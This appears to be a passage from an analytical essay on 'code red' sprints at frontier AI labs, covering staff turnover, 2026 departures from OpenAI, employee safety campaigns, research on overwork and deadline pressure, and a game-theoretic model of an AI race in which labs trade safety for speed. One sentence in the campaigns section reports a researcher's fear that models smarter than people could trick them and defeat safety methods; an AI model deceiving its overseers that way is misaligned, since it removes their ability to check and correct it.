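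Zeki's growth figures allow a correction for this. Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent* puts yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. At those rates, the 2025 ratios imply that about 7% of such staff leave Anthropic each year and about 21% leave OpenAI. SignalFire's two-year figures work out at 11% a year for Anthropic and 18% for OpenAI. Both datasets suggest that people really do leave OpenAI faster, at somewhere between 1.7 and 3 times the Anthropic rate, though these are rough estimates and neither dataset gives a reason for the difference.

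Rapid growth also explains an alarming estimate of staff tenure at Anthropic. The investor Paul Kedrosky put the median at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). A company that grows by 152% a year doubles in nine months, so half its staff would have been there for less than that even if nobody had ever left. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) notes that small headcounts and short histories make retention at Anthropic and OpenAI difficult to assess.

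DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. The starting figure could be too high, because Google merged Brain into DeepMind that quarter and Zeki may have counted Brain's staff as new arrivals. Former employees blame part of the decline on the laboratory's turn from open-ended science to Gemini, and tighter rules on publishing may have contributed. That part of the decline would then be a result of Google's lasting reorganisation rather than of any sprint. In the past year 25% of the researchers and engineers who left went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, which suggests that many were not looking for less demanding work.

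Counts of hires and exits also leave out people who change teams within a company. An employee whom Meta moved to an AI project against their wishes still counts as retained.

### OpenAI's departures in 2026

智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a Chinese article from July, counted at least 11 senior people who had left OpenAI since April. Two others, Lightcap and Sarah Friar, had changed roles or lost influence. Platformer names more people who left in 2026, including Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research. Nine of the 11 people in 智东西's count can be grouped by the reason they gave or the circumstances in which they left.

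| Reason or circumstance | Who left | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Fidji Simo | She told staff that her chronic illness had worsened |
| Closed, merged or reduced projects | Bill Peebles (Sora), Kevin Weil (science), Joanne Jang (OpenAI Labs) | Peebles defended variety in research as he left; for Weil and Jang, 智东西's inference |
| Move to a rival | Peter Hoeschele, Shameez Hemani and Anuj Saharan (data centres) | All three joined Meta after OpenAI's building plans slowed |
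| Safety work elsewhere | Joshua Achiam (chief futurist) | He said he wanted to continue it outside frontier labs |
| Products | Srinivas Narayanan (business applications) | He linked his decision to recent and coming products |

The other two were Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems, and Clive Chan, who worked on OpenAI's own chips.

Simo's departure comes closest to a case of overwork. She has postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a long-term condition that causes fatigue and dizziness, and she had taken medical leave earlier in the year. 智东西 suggests that her health could no longer withstand the company's pace. The pace may well have made her condition worse, but she had it before the code red and had herself pushed for much of what the code red required.

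Of those who left, Peebles is the most likely to have done so because of a sprint, though not because of its hours. Altman's memo asked for an eight-week pause on Sora, and OpenAI later closed Sora. Peebles wrote as he left that a research lab needs varied exploration to thrive in the long run. If the code red made it easier to close Sora, it probably contributed to his departure. Weil's team of about ten people became part of Codex, which by then was OpenAI's response to Anthropic rather than Google.

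The reasons people give for leaving are also only a rough guide. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab, stepped down in July 2026 after seven months in which she said she had been ill more often than at any other time in her life, according to 凤凰网. Two days later, reports said she was joining OpenAI to lead research on recursive self-improvement, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). The two reports don't necessarily conflict, since helping to run a startup may be more exhausting than leading a research group. But someone who recorded only her stated reason would have counted her as leaving frontier AI work, when she was apparently moving to one of the leading labs.

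The timing of a departure can also mislead. French-Owen says he left OpenAI because he had gone from founding a company to being one of 3,000 employees and wanted a fresh start, and that he was sorry to go. The dates alone would suggest burnout, since he left about a month after the Codex launch, following the hardest work he had done in years. He guesses that about 70% of departures by OpenAI's leaders happen because the company has grown so fast that their jobs have changed completely.

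It isn't clear that 11 departures is a high number. At the rate SignalFire's figures imply, about 5.5% of a group would leave in the three and a half months that 智东西 covers. Eleven exits would be normal for a group of 200 people and about four times the expected number for a group of 50. Journalists tend to define "senior" after someone has left, and their definition determines whether OpenAI had 50 or 200 people whose departure would have made the list.

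Other labs lost prominent people without a declared code red. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AlphaFold, announced in June that he was leaving Google, in the same week as Noam Shazeer. People also joined OpenAI during its code red. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes several key employees of Thinking Machines returning to OpenAI in January, midway through the eight weeks. One of them, Barret Zoph, had left again by July.

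### The campaigns over pace

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic organised openly in 2026, mainly over safety. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people backed a petition on "pacing the frontier". In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several of his remaining colleagues endorsed his concerns. After OpenAI researchers criticised a pro-AI political group, Greg Brockman dropped plans to give it another $25 million. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the speed at which its technology is advancing ultimately drives its policy positions.

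By November the argument had moved to models the public hadn't seen. *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026) summarises an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Some employees wanted to stop training such models, while others believed the companies could control them. One researcher feared that models smarter than people could trick them, which would defeat many current safety methods.

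Neither Curi nor Farrell mentions a demand for shorter hours, more leave or better pay. Many of the campaigners are among the best-paid employees in the world, and companies badly want to keep them. The clearest complaints about working conditions have come from people with less bargaining power, such as the contractors who rated Bard's answers and the Meta staff who felt drafted.

A slower race would probably shorten working weeks too, so the campaigners could improve conditions without asking for shorter hours. Fear of the technology can also make a job hard to bear. The Korean newspaper ETNews cites a Financial Times report that several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute had taken leave for psychological reasons. The institute has no product to sell, so competition for customers can't fully explain stress in this field.

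OpenAI fired three employees at the start of October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi presents this as a sign that the company has limited tolerance for dissent. The allegation concerns information rather than opinions, and the firings may have been unrelated to the campaigns. But they could make other employees less willing to speak to outsiders.

### A survey of staff before, during and after a sprint

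No public survey seems to have followed the same frontier lab employees through a sprint, compared the team that gains staff with the teams whose work stops, or asked a representative group of leavers whether a sprint affected their decision. An outside research group could do all three with a lab's cooperation.

The main difficulty is getting measurements from before the sprint, because nobody knows when a rival will release something alarming. Researchers would have to question a random sample of staff every month until leaders declared a sprint. Altman expects only one or two code reds a year, so they could wait more than a year for one.

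- Before the sprint, a two-minute monthly questionnaire would cover hours, sleep, exhaustion, clarity of priorities, willingness to raise a safety concern, and plans to leave.
- During the sprint, employees would answer the same questions every two weeks. Researchers would also record whether each person had joined the priority team, stayed on it, had a project paused, or carried on as usual.
- Afterwards, they would repeat the questions at one, three and six months, and follow people who had left the company as well as those who had stayed.

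Computer logs would help check the hours people remember working. The software company ActivTrak used them to study 9,140 office workers and found that those who used AI had workdays up to 90 minutes longer, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026). Such logs measure the span of a working day, including breaks, so they overstate the hours worked. Comparing logs from an ordinary month with logs from a sprint would still help show whether workdays got longer.

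Researchers would then compare the change in hours and exhaustion on the priority team with the change among people whose work carried on as usual. If weekly hours typically vary by about 12 from person to person, 90 people in each group would be enough to detect a five-hour difference. Detecting a doubling in the share who leave within six months, from about 9.5% to 19%, would take roughly 210 people in each group. OpenAI had 3,200 employees during its last known code red, so a single sprint could supply enough people, whereas a fair comparison of release quality would take many years. But results from one sprint might not apply to another with a different goal or length.

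The busiest people would be the least likely to answer a survey, so the sprint would look less demanding than it was. Researchers could estimate this bias by checking logs to see whether non-responders worked longer days. They would also have to keep individual answers from the employer, particularly those about safety concerns and plans to leave.

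## What research on rushed work and on races predicts

Nobody seems to have published a survey like that, but researchers have measured what long hours and tight deadlines do to other workers. They have also modelled what happens when emergencies recur or when rivals race. The people studied include Finnish students and women who made shells in the First World War, so the results apply only partly to a code red.

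### Long hours

In 1916 British investigators recorded munitions workers' weekly hours and output. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) uses those records to estimate how output changes as the working week gets longer. The main data are 122 weekly averages for four groups in one large factory: about 100 women turning fuse bodies, 40 women cutting screw threads, 56 men doing heavier work and 15 teenage boys. Most workers earned a piece rate, so the factory had good reason to count their output carefully. Their hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week, partly because of the army's demands, holidays and shortages of material, so the long weeks were not simply those when keen workers chose to stay late.

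Up to 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. After that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. A 70-hour week produced roughly as much as a 56-hour one. Working on Sundays, which left no day of rest, reduced output by about 10% for the same total hours, so 48 hours over six days yielded slightly more than 70 hours over seven.

If frontier labs followed the same curve, the 70-hour weeks that one former OpenAI employee described would already be past the peak. The effect of working even longer is uncertain. According to soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*, once the munitions workers passed 49 hours a week, working 1% longer raised their output by only about 0.17%, and even that gain was hard to distinguish from zero. In a modern call centre, 1% more daily hours was associated with about 0.9% more calls. If someone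 worked 90 hours a week instead of 70 during an eight-week sprint, the 160 extra hours would add the output of about 25 ordinary hours at the munitions rate, or 142 at the call-centre rate.

The lower figure seems the better guide for weeks this long, since call-centre staff presumably don't work 90 hours. But long hours could do more or less harm in programming than in shell-making. A tired programmer can introduce a fault that colleagues spend days finding, which is worse than the slower output of a tired lathe worker. On the other hand, researchers may spend some of a long day waiting for a training run to finish, which is less tiring than lifting shells.

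Fatigue also builds up. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, used the munitions records to examine whether a long week leaves too little time to recover before the next one, so that later work suffers. If so, a lab would get less from the eighth week of a sprint than from the first. Calvin French-Owen's team built Codex in seven weeks of very long days, but nobody knows how long the same team would have taken with its weekends free. The finding about Sundays is probably the easiest for a lab to use, because it would lose little by giving people one full day off a week, even if the munitions figures apply only loosely.

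### Deadlines in software work

Experiments on software tasks are closer to what labs do. Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014), in *Time Pressure*, asked 54 students to look for faults in the written requirements for a cash machine and a web shop, and to design test cases for them. Most students worked once under time pressure and once without it. The pressure came from a scoring rule that multiplied a student's points by 1.8 for finishing in five minutes, left them unchanged at 45 minutes, and cut them to a fifth at 85 minutes.

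| Average result | Under time pressure | Without time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found per hour | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Faults found in total | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Test case score per hour | 32.5 | 22.7 |
| Test case score in total | 23.6 | 23.5 |

Moderate pressure clearly sped up the students, who found faults 37% faster and designed test cases 43% faster. They reported no significant loss of motivation. They found slightly fewer faults in total, which could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate drop, and students who spent longer on the task tended to find more.

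In safety testing before a release, the total amount of testing matters more than its speed. If a lab's testers also sped up by 37%, the lab could shorten the testing window by about a quarter and still get the same amount done. If it halved the window, they would get only about two-thirds as much done. OpenAI's reported cut from months to days is far larger than either of these, so faster work can't have made up for it, although automated tests might have. The students were also doing a well-defined task for about an hour, with a few course points at stake. Looking for an unknown danger in a new model is much less well defined, and Mäntylä and colleagues recommend pressure only for limited periods and straightforward tasks.

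Time pressure may also affect what testers look for. *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (2023) reports experiments in which it made software testers more prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to check that a program does what it should and neglect ways it might fail.

Evidence from real companies is more mixed. Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, studied projects at a technology firm with $25 billion in annual revenue. They expected both kinds of pressure to follow a U-shaped curve, in which a little pressure shortens a project and too much lengthens it. They found this curve for budget pressure, in both project length and effort, but not for schedule pressure. They suspect that clients' involvement in the work had eroded the benefits of schedule pressure.

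An earlier study of a smaller firm, *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003), found the opposite for schedules. It measured pressure as the percentage by which managers cut a team's own estimate. Projects finished soonest when managers cut the estimate by 55%, and the cuts had no significant effect on quality. That figure isn't a reliable target for managers, because the sample was small and, if halving the schedule speeds up the work, the teams had probably given themselves a lot of spare time.

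A code red puts schedule pressure and budget pressure on different teams. The favoured team gets a tighter schedule but more staff and computing power. Teams that lose staff and chips face something closer to budget pressure, and the evidence that too much pressure backfires is stronger for budgets than for schedules. Accounts of sprints nearly always focus on the favoured team.

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that time pressure usually makes developers more efficient but lowers the quality of their work. Among the results with statistical tests, seven showed higher efficiency, two showed gains that reversed under heavy pressure, and two showed lower efficiency. Nine showed lower quality, and three showed no loss or an improvement. These counts record only the direction of each result, and some of the nine quality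 losses are weak enough to be due to chance. The reviewers suspect that quality falls mainly because people have less time, not because pressure makes them less able.

Two findings in the review suggest how a lab could limit the damage. In an experiment on manual testing, each hurried person found fewer faults, but a group of hurried people working separately found 71% more than unhurried ones for the same total effort. A sprint that brings in more testers could therefore be safer than a calm month with only a few, if someone sorts out the duplicate reports. In a survey of software teams, the harm from heavy pressure disappeared where leaders paced the work well by setting interim milestones and changing priorities. The daily calls in OpenAI's code red might serve this purpose or only add an interruption. No published account is detailed enough to tell.

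### When emergencies become routine

Each of these studies covers a single task or project. Kuutila and colleagues also describe a 19-month study of an internet start-up that grew from four students to a $125 million company and then went bankrupt. Its managers created a sense of emergency to speed up decisions. This worked at first, but faster growth seemed to call for even faster decisions, and eventually its decision-makers ignored valid objections because they had come to value speed over the quality of their decisions. This is only one company, but its sense of emergency resembles what Fidji Simo seemed to want when she described OpenAI as acting "as if" it were in a code red, with urgency and no end date.

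Repenning (2001), in *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*, offers a model of how a company gets stuck like this. "Fire fighting" here means moving engineers without warning to fix problems found late in a project. The imaginary company launches one product a year, and each product takes two years, so two are always under way. One is in its early phase, when engineers work out what customers want and how to avoid mistakes. The other is in design and testing, close to launch. The trouble spreads in a loop:

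1. The product close to launch turns out to have more faults than expected.
2. Managers move engineers to it from the younger product, because missing a launch is the one thing nobody forgives.
3. The younger product misses some of its early work.
4. A year later that product reaches design and testing with more faults than it would otherwise have had.
5. It needs extra engineers too, and managers take them from the next product.

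In the model, the share of design tasks that fail is *a* + *b*(1 − *f*). Here *f* is the share of early work that engineers completed the year before, *a* is the failure rate that no preparation can remove, and *b* is the part that preparation can prevent. Engineers must redo failed tasks, which may fail again, so the number of attempts needed to complete *D* design tasks is *D* divided by the success rate.

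In an invented example, each product needs 40 early tasks and 60 design tasks, and the engineers can do 120 tasks a year. A fifth of design tasks fail and must be redone if the early work was complete, and three-fifths do if engineers skipped it. With complete preparation, the design work takes 75 attempts, so the total of 115 tasks is within the engineers' capacity. With no preparation, the design work alone takes 150 attempts, 30 more than they can do in a year.

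The outcome then depends on how bad the first emergency is. If engineers still complete 60% of the early work in that year, the share rises to 66%, 74%, 84% and 96% in the following years and then to 100%. If they complete only 40%, it falls to 32%, then 16%, then zero. The company recovers by itself if the share is above 50%, but below that it ends up fighting fires permanently, with the same people and workload as before.

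Repenning's own simulation has a similar threshold. The company recovered when a single year's product needed 20% more work than usual, but never recovered when it needed 25% more, even though the workload went back to normal the next year. In *Past the Tipping Point*, Repenning, Gonçalves and Black compare this to the point at which an infection becomes an epidemic, and conclude that a company is more vulnerable the more fully it uses its engineers. Spare capacity absorbs the shock, though it can look like waste in an ordinary year. Managers also tend to misread the decline, blaming engineers for skipping the early work when the engineers are only following the managers' priorities.

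OpenAI's shift of resources from long-term research to ChatGPT and Google's neglect of coding while it was trying to match ChatGPT both fit this pattern, but neither proves that the loop occurred. OpenAI's problems with pre-training, a stage that depends heavily on preparation, started before the code red over Gemini 3, and a big training run can disappoint even when researchers do everything right.

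Frontier labs also have options that Repenning's imaginary company lacks. The company has to launch every year, while labs can delay or drop a model, as Google and OpenAI both did in 2026. Labs also grow very fast. In the invented example, raising capacity from 120 tasks to 160 would bring even the worst case back to full preparation within two years. A lab that doubles its staff in a year could clear almost any backlog, as long as it doesn't also double its projects. Altman's critics complained about this kind of growth in projects. Repenning's model is therefore most worrying for a lab whose plans grow faster than its staff and chips, or one that has stopped growing.

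### What it costs to move people

Even a single sprint loses some working time, because people who change projects are not useful straight away. Fred Brooks made the classic version of this point in the 1970s with Brooks's law, which Kuutila and colleagues quote as "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later".

Labs don't publish the figures needed to calculate how much work a real sprint gains and loses, so this example uses assumed numbers. Suppose a lab moves 40 people to its main product for eight weeks. They need two weeks to become useful there, and after the sprint they need two more to pick up their old work. The main product gains 40 × 6 = 240 person-weeks of work, while the paused projects lose 40 × 10 = 400.

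The transfer can still be worthwhile if a person-week on the main product is worth at least 400/240, or about 1.67, times as much as a person-week on the paused projects. In general, the required ratio is (*T* + *r*)/(*T* − *u*) regardless of how many people move, where *T* is the length of the sprint in weeks, *u* is the time people take to become useful and *r* is the time they take to resume their old work.

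| Scenario | Person-weeks gained | Person-weeks lost | How much more valuable the sprint's work must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks, two to become useful, two to resume | 240 | 400 | 1.67 times |
| The same, but each newcomer takes up half a colleague's time for the first two weeks | 200 | 400 | 2 times |
| Four weeks, two to become useful, two to resume | 80 | 240 | 3 times |
| Twelve weeks, two to become useful, two to resume | 400 | 560 | 1.4 times |
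| Eight weeks, half a week to become useful, half to resume | 300 | 340 | 1.13 times |
| Eight weeks, four to become useful, four to resume | 160 | 480 | 3 times |

When a lab reassigns staff, their familiarity with the new work matters most. Experienced ChatGPT engineers might settle into a closely related product within days, so almost any urgent task would justify moving them. Someone who moves from video generation to ChatGPT's memory features may need a month. A lab would do better to choose people by how quickly they can help than by whose project is easiest to pause.

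A transfer is also more likely to be worthwhile if delaying the paused work does little harm. In the first scenario the paused projects fall ten weeks behind, which may hardly matter for an experimental feature but could be expensive if the company was counting on revenue from an advertising project. If a project was going to be cancelled anyway, stopping it does no harm. The 40 people will also contribute less on average if the main product already has plenty of staff, because they will get the jobs that the existing team considered less important.

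Very short sprints are inefficient because people spend so much of them settling in. Longer sprints look better, and a permanent move looks best, since nobody has to return. This gives managers a sensible reason to let a sprint become a reorganisation, even without pressure from rivals. Frequent sprints are also inefficient. If a lab held two code reds a year, the upper end of Altman's forecast, and moved the same people each time, they would spend eight weeks, or 15% of the year, settling in and out.

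### A model of an AI race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, then working with Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled a race between *n* teams to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

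A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners. Each team chooses the level of safety that serves it best given what the others choose, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

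The risk of disaster depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, the risk is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero once μ reaches *en*.
- If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 1 − *n*μ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] while μ is below *en* − *e* + 1. Above that it is (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)μⁿ].
- If every team knows every capability, the risk is 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] while μ is below *e*. Above that, add (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ].

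The simplest case has two teams that know nothing, with μ = 1 and *e* = 1. Suppose both choose a safety level of 0.5. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But in the 50% of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. These cancel, so neither team wants to change its safety level, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

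| Teams | μ | *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk falls when teams are less hostile to each other and when skill counts for more in the race. Adding teams usually raises it. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable any of them are. When they can see each other's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, which means few if a rival is close behind.

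Frontier labs are closest to the last column, because they can try each other's models and read each other's benchmark scores. The race model therefore predicts that labs will be least careful when the leading models are almost level. OpenAI's one-week test of GPT-4o fits this prediction, though no rival is known to have prompted the deadline. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra just as Google was catching up contradicts it. A proper test would compare how long labs test their models with how far ahead the leader is, but labs don't publish their testing times.

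The model also describes a single race with one winner, whereas labs compete in a series of releases, and the lab in second place still has customers. Losing one round therefore harms a lab much less than losing the race does in the model, and the temptation to cut corners on any one release should be weaker. The model may fit better if labs come to believe that one particular system will decide who wins.

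It also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, when in practice the lab responsible often suffers most. The two-team example can include this as an extra loss *L* for the team that causes a disaster, with its own success still worth 1. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, the safety level becomes 0.5 + *L*/(1 + *L*), up to a maximum of 1. An extra loss of 0.5 cuts the risk from 50% to 17%, and an extra loss of 1 removes it. Because one realistic assumption changes the risk this much, the percentages in the table shouldn't be read as forecasts for real labs. The result also suggests that fines, lawsuits and lost customers could partly substitute for an agreement between rivals. They would do less to prevent a catastrophe so large that the company responsible would be no worse off than anyone else.

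The result about information doesn't necessarily count against publishing system cards. The teams in the race model learn only about capability, while system cards also report precautions and faults. Those details could reassure a rival that it needn't cut its own testing to keep up. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of building the trust that lowers enmity.

### Moves and countermoves between firms

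Research on ordinary companies suggests that rivals push each other to move faster. *The Red Queen effect* (Derfus, Maggitti and colleagues, 2008) examined more than 4,700 competitive actions by firms in several industries. A firm that took more actions performed better, but its rivals then acted more often and more quickly, which hurt the firm's performance. *Research by Curt Grimm and Ken Smith*, an account by the University of Maryland's Smith School of business, adds that the pace can hurt individual firms while making industries as a whole stronger.

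If the Red Queen effect applies to frontier labs, a successful sprint would bring a real but partly temporary benefit, because it alarms a rival. Events since 2022 seem to fit this pattern. ChatGPT alarmed Google, Google's Gemini 3 alarmed OpenAI, and neither company stayed ahead for long. The gaps between labs' flagship releases have also shrunk, as the effect would lead us to expect.

But the gaps could have shrunk for other reasons, such as more chips or AI tools that speed up programming. The study covers thousands of actions, which makes it better evidence than any sequence of AI releases, but in the industries it covers, a hasty move mostly hurts the firm that makes it. In the Maryland account, the surviving firms are "fitter" in the sense that they compete better. A lab can compete better by making its models more capable, by testing them less, or by doing both, and customers will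 notice greater capability much sooner than reduced testing.
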